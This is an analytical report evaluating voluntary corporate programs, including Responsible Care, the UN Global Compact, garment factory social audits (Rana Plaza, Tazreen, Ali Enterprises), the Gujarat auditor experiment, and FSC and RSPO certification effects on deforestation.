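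The two estimates differ by a factor of more than four, so the larger one deserves some suspicion. It uses regulatory pressure over pollution as an instrument, which assumes that this pressure affects accidents only by making companies join. But a company under that pressure might also replace leaky old equipment, and newer equipment may be less likely to explode. Still, both methods point to fewer accidents. A likely reason is that a code without penalties has a better chance of getting companies to do what is already in their financial interest, and an explosion destroys a company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

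A defender of the program responded to the pollution research by saying that the industry had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system", according to *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) in Duke University's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle. This did not rebut the findings about the old codes, but researchers could now test whether the new system worked better. From 2005 the association required independent auditors to certify each member's management system, with all audits due by the end of 2007. The requirement followed the model of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Auditors checked whether a company had procedures for setting and reviewing goals, not whether its emissions were low.

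*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change, over the years 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. A modest improvement from the audits could have gone undetected in noisy data. Both studies measured what certification added to membership, so they don't contradict the earlier finding on accidents.

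In a preliminary draft, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reported that members' emissions fell after certification. Other scholars cited this as a sign that outside monitoring had fixed the program, but the finding does not appear in the published article. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The research may well have helped to change the rules, but the later studies give little reason to think that the new rules changed emissions or accidents.

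### The Global Compact: cheap and costly conduct

The UN Global Compact is harder to evaluate because no agency records how well companies respect human rights. Members endorse ten principles on human rights, labor, the environment and corruption. A company joins by sending a letter from its chief executive and remains a member by reporting on its own progress. Nobody at the Compact verifies the reports. In 2010 the Compact's director, Georg Kell, defended this by saying that the Compact kept the entry barrier "intentionally low" so that companies with serious problems could join and learn from others. When UN inspectors criticized the lack of monitoring a year later, the Compact replied that it had excluded more than 2,000 companies, as Common Dreams (2011) reported. But it expelled companies for failing to submit reports, regardless of their conduct.

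Earlier researchers had found that members were more likely than non-members to have human rights policies. This is weak evidence that joining changes corporate behavior, because companies that already had such policies may have been the ones that joined, and because a company can have a policy without following it.

Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tried to solve both problems. They used ratings of 2,950 listed American companies from 2000 to 2010, in which analysts recorded "strengths" and "concerns" separately. A company earned a strength for things like a recycling program or a human rights policy, even if it achieved little, and a concern for things like hazardous waste, substantial emissions or a major labor controversy among its suppliers. Berliner and Prakash treat strengths as cheap to earn and concerns as costly to fix. This has some independent support,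 since an earlier team had found that the environmental concerns tracked real pollution and legal compliance, while the environmental strengths did not.

After joining, members gained about one more strength and about half a concern more than non-members over the same period. They improved on measures that are cheap to improve and got worse on the costly ones. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members benefited from the UN's good reputation without making expensive changes.

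Several objections apply, and some of them are serious.

- **The sample contains only 42 members**, all of them listed American companies. Berliner and Prakash reply that such companies dominate supply chains and that no global program can afford to fail with them. That is fair, but it doesn't show what happened among the Compact's many smaller members elsewhere.
- **Companies may have joined because they were heading into trouble.** Future members already had more concerns than other companies before they joined. To address this, Berliner and Prakash matched members with outsiders of similar size and profit in the same sector, which cut the estimated effect on concerns by about half but left it positive. They did not match on whether a company's concerns were already rising, which matters most here.
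- **The instruments may be flawed.** The authors used the number of *other* companies in the same sector that had joined, in the US and in seven other countries, and the estimated effect on concerns became five times as large. But if a scandal hits mining, say, more mining companies will join *and* analysts will find more fault with all of them. Both instruments share this weakness, so their agreement is little comfort.
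- **The ratings partly measure publicity.** A labor "concern" means a controversy that somebody noticed, and 83 percent of the companies scored zero on every concern, which may mean clean conduct or that nobody looked. A company that joins a UN program and starts publishing reports might attract more attention. Berliner and Prakash tested this with a model that separates companies with nothing to find from those that nobody had examined. It suggested that members received more scrutiny of their strengths but not of their concerns, and the main result held. The model could not control for fixed differences between companies, however, so it answers the objection only in part.

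The division between cheap and costly actions is also imprecise. One of the concerns is the production of agricultural chemicals, and a pesticide company is unlikely to remove that concern by following the ten principles more faithfully.

The study therefore supports only the limited conclusion that, among large American companies, membership brought no visible improvement in the conduct that is expensive to change. The evidence that joining made this conduct worse is weaker. *The United Nations global compact*, a companion article by the same two scholars, makes the much more defensible claim that the Compact had not yet been shown to be capable of producing across-the-board improvements beyond what members would have done anyway.

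### How little of this evidence exists

Although the main result of their draft did not last, Vidovic and colleagues usefully observed that the case against American voluntary environmental programs rested mainly on studies of three: the early Responsible Care; Sustainable Slopes, a program for ski resorts; and 33/50, a government program to cut toxic releases, which ended in 1995. Researchers disagree even about 33/50. Some found that participants cut emissions more than other companies, while others found no benefit after accounting for which companies chose to join.

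Multistakeholder initiatives have had less scrutiny of this kind, and few of the oldest had recently measured their effects on people, even without a comparison group. Researchers have studied farm certification more, but *Progress and pitfalls* (2021), a systematic review of the literature on 13 agricultural standards, was written in response to a decade of growing calls for robust evaluations. Forests are easier to study because satellites photograph both certified and uncertified land.

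Few such comparisons exist because data on non-members are often unavailable. King and Lenox could make theirs only because American law required every sizable chemical plant to publish its emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. A lack of evidence is therefore only a weak reason to doubt a scheme in a field where nobody keeps records on non-members, but a stronger one if the scheme could have collected those records itself. A scheme with more applicants than it can audit could choose at random which ones join this year and which wait until next year, then collect the same data from both groups. Because the groups would differ only by chance at the start, the scheme could find out whether it works without using instrumental variables or matching.

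## Why audits of supplier factories missed deadly hazards

American chemical plants must publish their emissions, but nobody publishes a similar record of fire exits or working hours in the factories that sew clothes for foreign brands. Buyers and labor schemes rely on social audits instead, so a judgment of such a scheme can be only as reliable as its audits. Between September 2012 and April 2013, about 1,500 people died in three factory buildings in Pakistan and Bangladesh, all of which auditors had visited.

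### How a social audit works and where it goes wrong

Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) draws on interviews with 20 current or former auditors and 23 supplier and brand representatives, most of them anonymous. Their accounts explain how audits fail but not how often, so an evaluator should also check audit data for signs of each type of failure.

The factory often chooses and pays its own auditor. Of the 70 brands that bought from one large supplier, nearly half made the factory pay for its audits, which cost between $645 and $3,700 each. The owner of an auditing firm told Human Rights Watch that suppliers shop around to learn whether an auditor is "strict or flexible", and hint at 50 or 100 more audits to come. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found evidence that this pressure works. In nearly 17,000 audits by one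 of the world's largest auditing firms, auditors listed fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did.

A factory may know the exact date of an audit in advance, a window of dates, or nothing. Consultants in China, Bangladesh, India and Malaysia sell help preparing for audits. According to one auditing expert, they coach workers, falsify records, clear blocked exits and unlock doors for the day. An evaluator can test whether factories are staging their audits by comparing announced with unannounced visits. If they are, auditors will find padlocked doors mainly on unannounced visits but missing staircases about equally on both, because a manager can remove a padlock for a day but can't add a staircase that quickly.

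Auditing firms measure time on site in auditor days, so two auditors who spend two days in a factory use four. The industry's trade body, the Association of Professional Social Compliance Auditors, sets a minimum of one auditor day for a factory with fewer than 100 workers. One widely used program allows five for a factory with more than 2,000. At eight hours a day, that leaves at most 72 seconds per worker to cover wages, hours, safety and everything else. By contrast, investigators who spent 100 staff days on one Asian manufacturer found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. When time is short, auditors report very little about abuses that workers would describe only to someone they trust. The Cornell labor scholar Sarosh Kuruvilla and a colleague analyzed 21,041 audit reports from 2011 to 2017 and found an average of fewer than one forced labor violation for every ten audits.

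Auditors check pay and hours against the factory's own records, and some factories keep two sets. *New academic research finds many audits are unreliable* (Judd and Kuruvilla 2020) reports that about 45 percent of 40,458 audits were unreliable. The article's original version in The Conversation, *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, reports that more than half of the 31,652 audits in China and India relied on falsified or unreliable information. Together, these figures imply a share below about 30 percent in the study's other 11 countries. The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. Falsification therefore makes factories look more compliant, and a scheme whose members get better at faking time cards will appear to be reducing overtime.

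Interviews with workers could expose the fake records, but workers may hide problems because they know that after a bad audit the factory could lose its orders and they could lose their jobs. One auditor in Thailand and Myanmar kept hearing that nobody worked overtime, and learned to check indirectly by asking workers whether they had visited the pagoda on Sunday. Interviews away from the factory are safer for workers, but only 10 percent of 250 fashion brands in a 2020 survey reported using them.

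ELEVATE, a large auditing firm, also surveys workers through a phone app. In India, 28 percent of respondents said they had experienced sexual harassment, while 0.8 percent of the firm's audits detected inhumane treatment of any kind. The gap looks worse given that the first figure is a share of workers and the second is a share of audits, because if more than a quarter of workers have been harassed, most sizable factories should have at least one case. Workers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer the survey, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

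The auditor's draft then goes to a supervisor. An auditor in Myanmar submitted more than 20 findings on one factory and got back a report with nine, because the brand wanted the factory to pass. Another auditor had to report compulsory pregnancy tests by email instead of in the audit report. Outsiders could detect such omissions only by comparing drafts with final reports, and auditing firms don't publish either.

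Finally, somebody has to pay for the corrections an audit report recommends. When the labor investigators Transparentem found migrant workers at eight Malaysian garment factories who had paid for their own recruitment, they contacted 46 brands. Thirty-four agreed to work on a solution, and eight contributed money toward repaying the workers. When corrections aren't funded, audit data show the same finding year after year, or a better rating with no record of spending.

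### Ali Enterprises: a certificate three weeks before the fire

On September 11, 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. RINA, an Italian auditing company, had certified the factory to the SA8000 labor standard three weeks earlier, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of the workers. Short and colleagues call these clear violations of SA8000, so the hazards were within the scope of the audit.

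In a 2018 complaint, survivors and labor groups alleged that RINA had based the certificate on a "deficient and incorrect audit report" (Clean Clothes Campaign, *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory*). They also asked RINA to publish the report. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the inspectors overlooked the locks and bars, found the doors opened for their visit, or saw the problem and left it out, and each possibility would call for a different reform.

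The complaint went to Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. It can mediate and make recommendations, but it can't award damages. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy NCP recommends auditor RINA make a humanitarian gesture* reports that the office saw merit in the complaint and proposed that RINA pay $400,000 and meet the families to express sympathy. That was less than $1,600 for each person who died. RINA denied liability and refused to sign, so the office could only recommend a humanitarian gesture. The campaigners later said in an open letter that RINA had not answered when they asked what it had done about the recommendations.

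### Tazreen: warnings that nobody acted on

Auditors did flag hazards at Tazreen Fashions, near Dhaka. An assessor for Walmart rated the factory "high risk" in May 2011, and a second inspection that August rated it "medium risk", according to documents that WBUR (2012) described. The violations included missing fire alarms, too few extinguishers and blocked escape routes, according to WSR Network, a group that promotes worker-led alternatives to social audits. The inspectors didn't specifically check whether the factory had working emergency exits.

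On November 24, 2012, a fire killed 111 people there. After the alarms sounded, managers told workers to go back to work. A fire department director said that far fewer people would have died if there had been even one emergency exit.

More than one buyer had been warned of safety violations. An audit for the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a program run by companies, also found violations. According to EHS Today's *Are Wal-Mart's Clothes Washed in Blood*, the report went into a confidential database and nobody followed up on it. Worker Rights Consortium's *Factory* (2012) concludes that Walmart's audits never led to fire safety improvements.

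Walmart said that a supplier had subcontracted work to Tazreen without authorization. But Human Rights Watch (2013) reported that documents found after the fire suggest intermediaries had placed at least six orders there on Walmart's behalf in the previous 12 months. Even if Walmart knew nothing of these orders, its own inspectors' warnings had not stopped its suppliers from using the factory. A more honest auditor would have changed little at Tazreen, because the factory already had a "high risk" rating and no buyer was willing to pay for fire exits or stop buying.

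### Rana Plaza: an audit that left out the building

The Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,130 people. A few months earlier, the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland had audited Phantom Apparel, one of the building's five garment factories, for a BSCI member. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Textile industry certificates more for show than safety*, TÜV Rheinland failed to address building safety and construction flaws.

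Labor auditors are not structural engineers, which is a fair defense of an individual auditor who missed a structural hazard. But it doesn't help the buyer, who may take a satisfactory report to mean that the building is safe to work in. It also answers only part of the complaint that the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) and its partners filed in 2016. They alleged that the auditors had also missed child labor, restrictions on union rights and disciplinary measures against workers, all of which social audits ordinarily cover.

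Germany's National Contact Point closed the complaint against the auditing company in July 2018 without an agreement between the parties. It acknowledged that factory auditing needed reform and recommended that the industry discuss whether to publish audit reports and whether factory owners should pay for audits, according to ECCHR's *German Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledges need for reform of factory audits* (2018). By then, many retailers had been funding repairs for years under a binding safety agreement.

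### How the choice of auditor changes the report

The audits in the study by Short and colleagues covered nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Apart from who paid, the makeup of the audit team affected how many violations it reported. Teams reported fewer if a member had audited the same factory before, if they had less experience or less training in auditing, or if they were all men. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) reports that formal education made no significant difference.

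Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors look again at what they noticed last time and come to see things as the managers do, so they recommend rotating auditors. But when brands control the rotation, they can replace auditors who report violations, which teaches auditors to be lenient. An Indonesian auditor told Human Rights Watch that after he failed a factory for paying less than the minimum wage and hiding working hours, the brand hired another firm.

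These results also have a less worrying explanation. A returning auditor may find fewer problems because the factory has fixed those reported last time, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run. Statistical controls can reduce this doubt but not remove it, because the study used only the auditors' reports and had no independent measure of what they missed.

If audits worked as intended, factories that score higher on a buyer's audits should at least have better conditions. Harvard Business School's *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling* summarizes a study by Kuruvilla and colleagues that tested this in Chinese factories supplying two companies. Factories with higher scores did not have fewer violations on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security. Because the study covered suppliers to only two companies, this evidence is suggestive at best.

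### The Gujarat experiment

To find out whether and why auditors misreport, researchers need to repeat the auditors' measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 the state has required many of its dirtiest plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the regulator. The system already had safeguards that reformers recommend for social audits. Auditors needed technical degrees, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar a firm that filed false reports. But the plants chose their auditors and paid them about $480 per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800. Many auditors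 were evidently skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. In 2009 the researchers and the regulator randomly moved about half of them to a new system with four changes:

- Each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
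- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table uses the study's estimates to compare the two sets of readings for eight pollutants.

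| Readings within the legal limit | According to the auditors | According to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% |
| New system | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about four-fifths. For airborne particles, 73 percent of the old system's readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. An evaluator who sees results bunched just inside a limit, whether in pollution readings or in factories that all report 59-hour weeks under a 60-hour cap, should suspect that someone is falsifying the figures to suit the client.

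Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment. The average at those plants was 191, and the legal limit was 30. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, and limiting the influence of extreme readings lowers the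 estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Compliance with the legal limits barely rose because the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or ordered a power cut in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than 50 percent over.

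The experiment is strong evidence that the problem was the auditors' incentives rather than inspection itself. The auditors could measure pollution well once someone other than the plant picked them, paid them and checked their work. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since auditors reported much more pollution when it began, but that comparison was not randomized. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade after two years if auditors and re-checkers began to collude.

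Applying the Gujarat result to garment factories also requires a repeat measurement and a penalty. Repeating a measurement is easy for fire exits, alarms and staircases but much harder for harassment. Gujarat's regulator could penalize a plant by cutting off its electricity, whereas most auditors of garment factories report to a buyer who may prefer not to lose a cheap supplier. The reform might well have exposed the barred windows at Ali Enterprises, but at Tazreen it would have given the same buyers another accurate warning.

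### The auditing industry's reply

RINA said that it had audited Ali Enterprises according to the rules and could not solve the auditing industry's problems on its own. Evidence from Gujarat partly supports the second claim. A firm there that charged what a proper audit cost would have lost work to cheaper rivals, and reform came from outside the market, with a regulator's backing. But one firm's inability to reform the industry doesn't excuse certifying a factory with locked exits. If the rules allowed RINA to certify that factory, there is equal reason to doubt SA8000 certificates elsewhere.

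ELEVATE concedes that social audits are not designed to detect "sensitive" abuses such as harassment and forced labor, and its own surveys support this. Buyers can therefore no longer cite a clean audit as evidence that a factory has no forced labor. The concession does not extend to problems with fire exits, which are easy to see and not sensitive.

Some audit reports already contain such a warning. Reports under a widely used Sedex program include a disclaimer that an audit "does not confirm" compliance with laws or industry standards, according to a Human Rights Watch review excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Sedex did not commit to putting the disclaimer on its website. Because the reports are unpublished, the workers whose safety is at stake never see the disclaimer.

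Auditors also say, largely correctly, that clients set the budget and that only the brand or the factory can fix what they find. Auditing firms have shown they can uncover hidden abuses when a client pays for 100 staff days, but clients rarely do so unless a scandal has made front-page news or the United States is threatening an import ban. This is a good defense of the auditors, but it doesn't make the ordinary two-day audit more reliable evidence.

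A scheme could pick one in five of its audited factories at random and send a second team within two weeks of the first, unannounced and paid from a central fund. It could then publish both sets of findings, so that an evaluator doesn't have to take either side's word for it. The second team should start with things that a manager can't easily explain away, such as the number of exits that open. If it finds many more locked doors than the first team did, the evaluator should stop relying on the scheme's audits and look for a measure of harm that doesn't depend on them.

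## Measuring the effect of forest and palm oil certification on deforestation

Researchers have used satellite images, which managers can't influence by preparing for an inspection, to test whether certification reduces deforestation. They have studied certificates from the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which mainly cover logging, and from the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO). Most of the strongest FSC studies found no detectable effect on forest loss. The main RSPO study found that certification slowed clearing by about a third, but the certified plantations had so little forest left that this saved only 21 square kilometers across Indonesia.

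### From satellite images to an estimate

An evaluator needs a map of forest loss, the boundaries of each property and the dates of its certificates. One common set of maps, made from Landsat images, gives the share of each 30-meter square that was under tree canopy in 2000 and the year, if any, when the canopy disappeared. The evaluator lays the property boundaries over the map, adds up the forest that each property lost each year, and divides by the forest it still had. The evaluator then uses matching and difference-in-differences to test whether clearing slowed more on certified properties than on similar uncertified ones.

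Boundaries are often harder to get than images. For *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2017) obtained some plantation outlines from the RSPO and traced others from maps in audit reports. For uncertified plantations, they used lists of leases with gaps and errors because Indonesia has no complete central register. For *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, a study of Mexico, Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015) dropped 37 of 101 certified forests because they could not match them to land records or lacked the certificate dates.

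The choice of starting year can reverse the verdict, as this invented pair of palm oil estates shows.

| Forest left, in square kilometers | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estate certified in 2010 | 40 | 4 | 3 |
| Estate never certified | 40 | 20 | 14 |

Since 2010, the certified estate has lost 25 percent of its forest and the neighboring estate 30 percent. The certified estate cleared one square kilometer in that time and its neighbor cleared six, so a buyer who wants to avoid recent deforestation should prefer the certified estate's oil. Since 2000, however, the certified estate has lost more than 90 percent of its forest and its neighbor 65 percent. Neither comparison isolates the effect of certification, because the two estates were losing forest at very different rates before 2010.

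The measured effect also depends on how the evaluator defines forest. An evaluator who counts all land with at least 30 percent canopy cover will include rubber gardens, regrowth and heavily logged land that the scheme was never meant to protect. Carlson and colleagues counted only land with more than 90 percent canopy cover and excluded tree plantations. When they lowered the threshold to 60 or 30 percent, they could no longer detect an effect of certification.

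Control plots need to have faced similar pressure to clear forest, so Carlson and colleagues compared plantations on the same island, then repeated the test within the same district and within the same company. Comparing plantations within one company removes differences in company policy, but a company might protect its certified plantation and clear an uncertified one instead.

### Logging certificates in five countries

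| Place | Comparison | Result for forest cover |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 64 certified properties with 2,946 others | No detectable effect |
| Indonesia (Kalimantan) | 67 villages in certified logging areas with 33 matched villages | About 5 percentage points more forest, but only weak statistical support |
| Peru | Certified with similar uncertified forest | No detectable effect |
| Cameroon | Certified with similar uncertified forest | No detectable effect |
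| Chile | Certified with uncertified forest, before and after certification | Less natural forest turned into plantations |

Certified forests in Mexico differed from uncertified ones even before certification. They averaged about 19,000 hectares, six times the average for the others, and were farther from cities. Campaigners had also chosen to start with well-managed forests. Blackman and colleagues tried to remove this selection effect in several ways, including by comparing certified properties only with themselves in years without a certificate. None of the comparisons showed an effect on deforestation from 2001 to 2012, though the estimates pointed to slightly more clearing under certification.

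The Mexican study could have missed a modest benefit from certification. The properties lost only about 0.1 percent of their area a year, which left little clearing to prevent, and the margin of error in the matched comparison runs from roughly a quarter less clearing to about 80 percent more. But an earlier analysis by Blackman and other colleagues suggests that any benefit was small. Of the more than 1,000 corrections that auditors required of 35 Mexican forests, most concerned minor procedural issues.

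The more favorable result comes from Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. In *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) estimated that certification raised forest cover by about 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Villages in certified areas also reported less air pollution, fewer respiratory infections and less malnutrition. Satellite data showed no significant change in the number of fires. Certified villages had nearly 4 square kilometers more "perforated" forest on average, meaning forest at the edge of interior gaps, which were probably made by selective logging.

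The 5-point estimate warrants caution. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, and all 67 villages lie in the concessions of four companies, most of which received certificates around 2006, two years before the data end. The method also compares forest loss in 2000–06 with loss in 2006–08, and the formula as printed does not adjust for the first period being three times as long. A village that lost one point of forest cover every year would appear to have slowed its loss by four points (six minus two), even though its rate was constant. If certified villages had been losing forest at a steady but faster rate than the others, part of the estimated effect would come from the unequal periods.

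Komives, Arton and colleagues (2018), in *Conservation Impacts of Voluntary Sustainability Standards*, counted the studies of Chile, Mexico, Peru and Cameroon as the four strongest on FSC certification and forest cover. Chile was the exception, probably because certification there affected whether natural forest was replaced with plantations, a change that satellites can detect. Carlson and colleagues reported that earlier studies of logging, timber plantations and coffee, including the Chilean study, found reductions of between 2 and 25 percent.

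Most FSC forests are working forests, where the main question is how carefully a company logs. Loggers normally remove some canopy, and it grows back. Satellite studies of tree cover have not checked whether a company logged where its plan allowed or left its reserves alone. In Cameroon, one study found that certification reduced the volume of timber harvested by 18 percent, but Miteva and colleagues warn that its design doesn't support a firm conclusion. If the reduction was real, a map of cleared land could easily have failed to show it. However, a strong study in Sweden found that certification did not reduce forest degradation.

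A forest can keep its canopy and still lose its wildlife to hunters, so animal counts are another test of certification. Zwerts and colleagues (2024) found more mammals in FSC-certified forests than in uncertified ones, including more large species and more species of high conservation priority, according to *How are sustainability standards driving real-world change?* by ISEAL, an umbrella body for standard-setting schemes. This is encouraging, but certified forests in both Mexico and Kalimantan were more remote than others, and remote forests may hold more animals anyway. A convincing comparison has to account for distance from roads and towns, and ideally would include animal counts from before certification.

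### Palm oil: a third less clearing

Palm oil companies clear forest completely, so researchers can use satellite images to test the effect of certification more directly. Since November 2005 the RSPO has barred certified growers from planting on primary forest or on land of "high conservation value". Until 2018, growers could still clear much of the logged or degraded forest outside those areas.

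Carlson and colleagues assembled data on 2,331 plantations covering about 188,000 square kilometers of Indonesia. Of these plantations, 163 were certified or had formally begun the process. The researchers tracked forest loss from 2001 to 2015 and matched certified plantations with others that had similar characteristics and clearing rates up to 2008. They estimated that certified plantations lost 6.6 percent of their remaining forest a year and would have lost 9.8 percent without certification. This is the 33 percent reduction that the study is known for.

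| Outcome | Estimated effect of certification | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dense forest | 33 percent less loss | Chance alone would produce such a result about 3 times in 100 |
| Primary forest | 36 percent less loss | About 5 times in 100, just short of the usual standard |
| Forest on peat | None detected | Weak, because few plantations had any |
| Fire | None established | Fires had already become rarer years before certification |
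| Kalimantan only | 40 percent less loss of dense forest | Strong |
| Sumatra only | None detected | Weak, because almost no forest remained |

Certified plantations had far fewer fires than others after 2009. But this difference appeared several years before the owners sought certification, so Carlson and colleagues did not attribute it to certification.

The peat result matters because drained peat releases large amounts of carbon. The rules at the time banned only "extensive" planting on peat, meaning more than 100 hectares. There were so few plantations to study that finding no detectable effect is only weak evidence that certification failed on peat, but the study doesn't show that it worked there either.

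Carlson and colleagues could not test whether growers obeyed the RSPO's rules, because growers did not have to publish the boundaries of their high-conservation-value areas. Certified plantations cleared 91 square kilometers of forest after starting the certification process. All of that clearing may have been permitted, or some of it may have broken the rules. Carlson told Mongabay (*Study RSPO certification prunes deforestation in Indonesia but not by much*, 2017) that she did not want buyers to abandon the RSPO, but that the standard as then written was not enough for companies that had promised zero deforestation.

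The RSPO added strong zero-deforestation criteria in late 2018, so these estimates apply to the earlier, weaker rules. The estimates also may not apply outside Indonesia. In Guatemala, a study led by the University of Michigan found no evidence that a palm oil certification program effectively protected forests, according to McGill University's *Palm oil plantations and deforestation in Guatemala*.

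### Why a third came to 21 square kilometers

The less forest plantations have left, the less a given percentage reduction in deforestation can save. Certified plantations had 330 square kilometers of dense forest in 2015 and had cleared 91 square kilometers since starting the certification process, so they began with about 420 square kilometers, or 2.4 percent of their land.

Carlson and colleagues calculated that certification had prevented the loss of 21 square kilometers of forest by 2015, so without it the plantations would have cleared about 112 square kilometers instead of 91. Measured by area, that is a cut of 19 percent rather than 33 percent. One likely reason for the difference is that averaging plantation rates gives a plantation with a tiny patch of forest as much weight as one with a large forest.

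The 21 square kilometers of forest loss that certification prevented average about 13 hectares for each certified plantation. That area is equal to less than 0.1 percent of the almost 23,900 square kilometers of forest that all plantations in Kalimantan and Sumatra lost between 2000 and 2015.

Uncertified plantations held more than 99 percent of the 38,286 square kilometers of forest remaining inside Indonesian palm oil plantations in 2015, when the overall clearing rate was 4 percent a year. If certification had reduced clearing by a third on all of that land, it would have saved about 500 square kilometers of forest a year. Nobody knows whether the effect would have carried over to companies that had not volunteered. But getting plantations with forest to join would clearly have saved more of it than a somewhat stricter rule for plantations already certified.

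Companies had several reasons to leave forested land out of certification. A plantation needs a working mill before it can seek certification, so its owner has usually already cleared enough land to supply one. Members could also choose which plantations to certify first, and typically began with the oldest. Of the 59 RSPO members in the data, only 34 had certified any plantation. Indonesian law gave companies another reason, because it required them to use all the arable land they leased, even where it was forested. A company that wanted to avoid deforestation might give up a forested lease, and another company could then take it.

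### Forest cleared before the certificate

By 2015, certified plantations had lost 84 percent of the forest they had in 2000, while uncertified ones had lost 38 percent. About 95 percent of the loss on certified plantations happened before they began certification. Certified palm oil therefore usually comes from land that a company cleared before starting certification.

That history may have nothing to do with the RSPO. Certified plantations were older, with an average first planting date of 1993, and clearing slows once a company has planted what it needs. But companies that expected to seek certification had a reason to clear forest before the rules applied to them. From 2010 the RSPO could penalize growers that developed land without first assessing its conservation value.

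To look for such a rush, Carlson and colleagues matched plantations only on their records up to 2003, the year before the RSPO was founded. On this comparison, four to eight years before certification, plantations that were later certified cleared forest 36 percent faster than similar ones. After certification they cleared it 20 percent more slowly, but that reduction was no longer statistically significant. Matching up to 2003 allows for the possibility that the prospect of certification caused fast clearing between 2003 and 2008, which matching up to 2008 treats as a fixed difference between plantations.

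In *Correction to Supporting Information*, Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues later corrected the table behind this test. The correction's excerpted figures correspond to reductions in clearing of 20 to 47 percent after certification, depending on the model, and only some are significant. So it is fairly likely that clearing slowed after certification, but how much is uncertain.

Certified plantations lost nearly 1,570 square kilometers of forest between 2000 and the start of the certification process. If growers cleared just 1.4 percent of that because they expected to seek certification, they destroyed as much forest as certification had saved by 2015. Carlson and colleagues point out that the net effect could improve over time if certified plantations keep their remaining forest while others go on clearing theirs. A scheme can reduce the incentive to clear land early by setting a cut-off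 date in the past and refusing to certify any land cleared after it.

### Leakage and smallholders

If certified plantations clear less forest, their owners or competitors may clear more elsewhere to meet the same demand. This leakage can cancel the benefit and also bias comparisons between certified and uncertified plantations. Suppose each group would clear 50 square kilometers without certification, and certification shifts 10 square kilometers of clearing from the certified group to the uncertified one. The total is still 100 square kilometers, but an evaluator who compares the certified group's 40 with the other group's 60 will credit the scheme with saving 20.

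*Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification* (Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict, 2020), which shares authors with the certification study, tested for this by looking for changes in forest loss beyond the certified plantations. According to *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance but no additionality* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026), increased clearing outside the land that Indonesia zones as State Forest offset the reductions from certification. Near certified mills, forest loss fell in some government land zones and rose in others, so an evaluator who checked only one kind of land could have concluded either that certification reduced forest loss or that it increased it.

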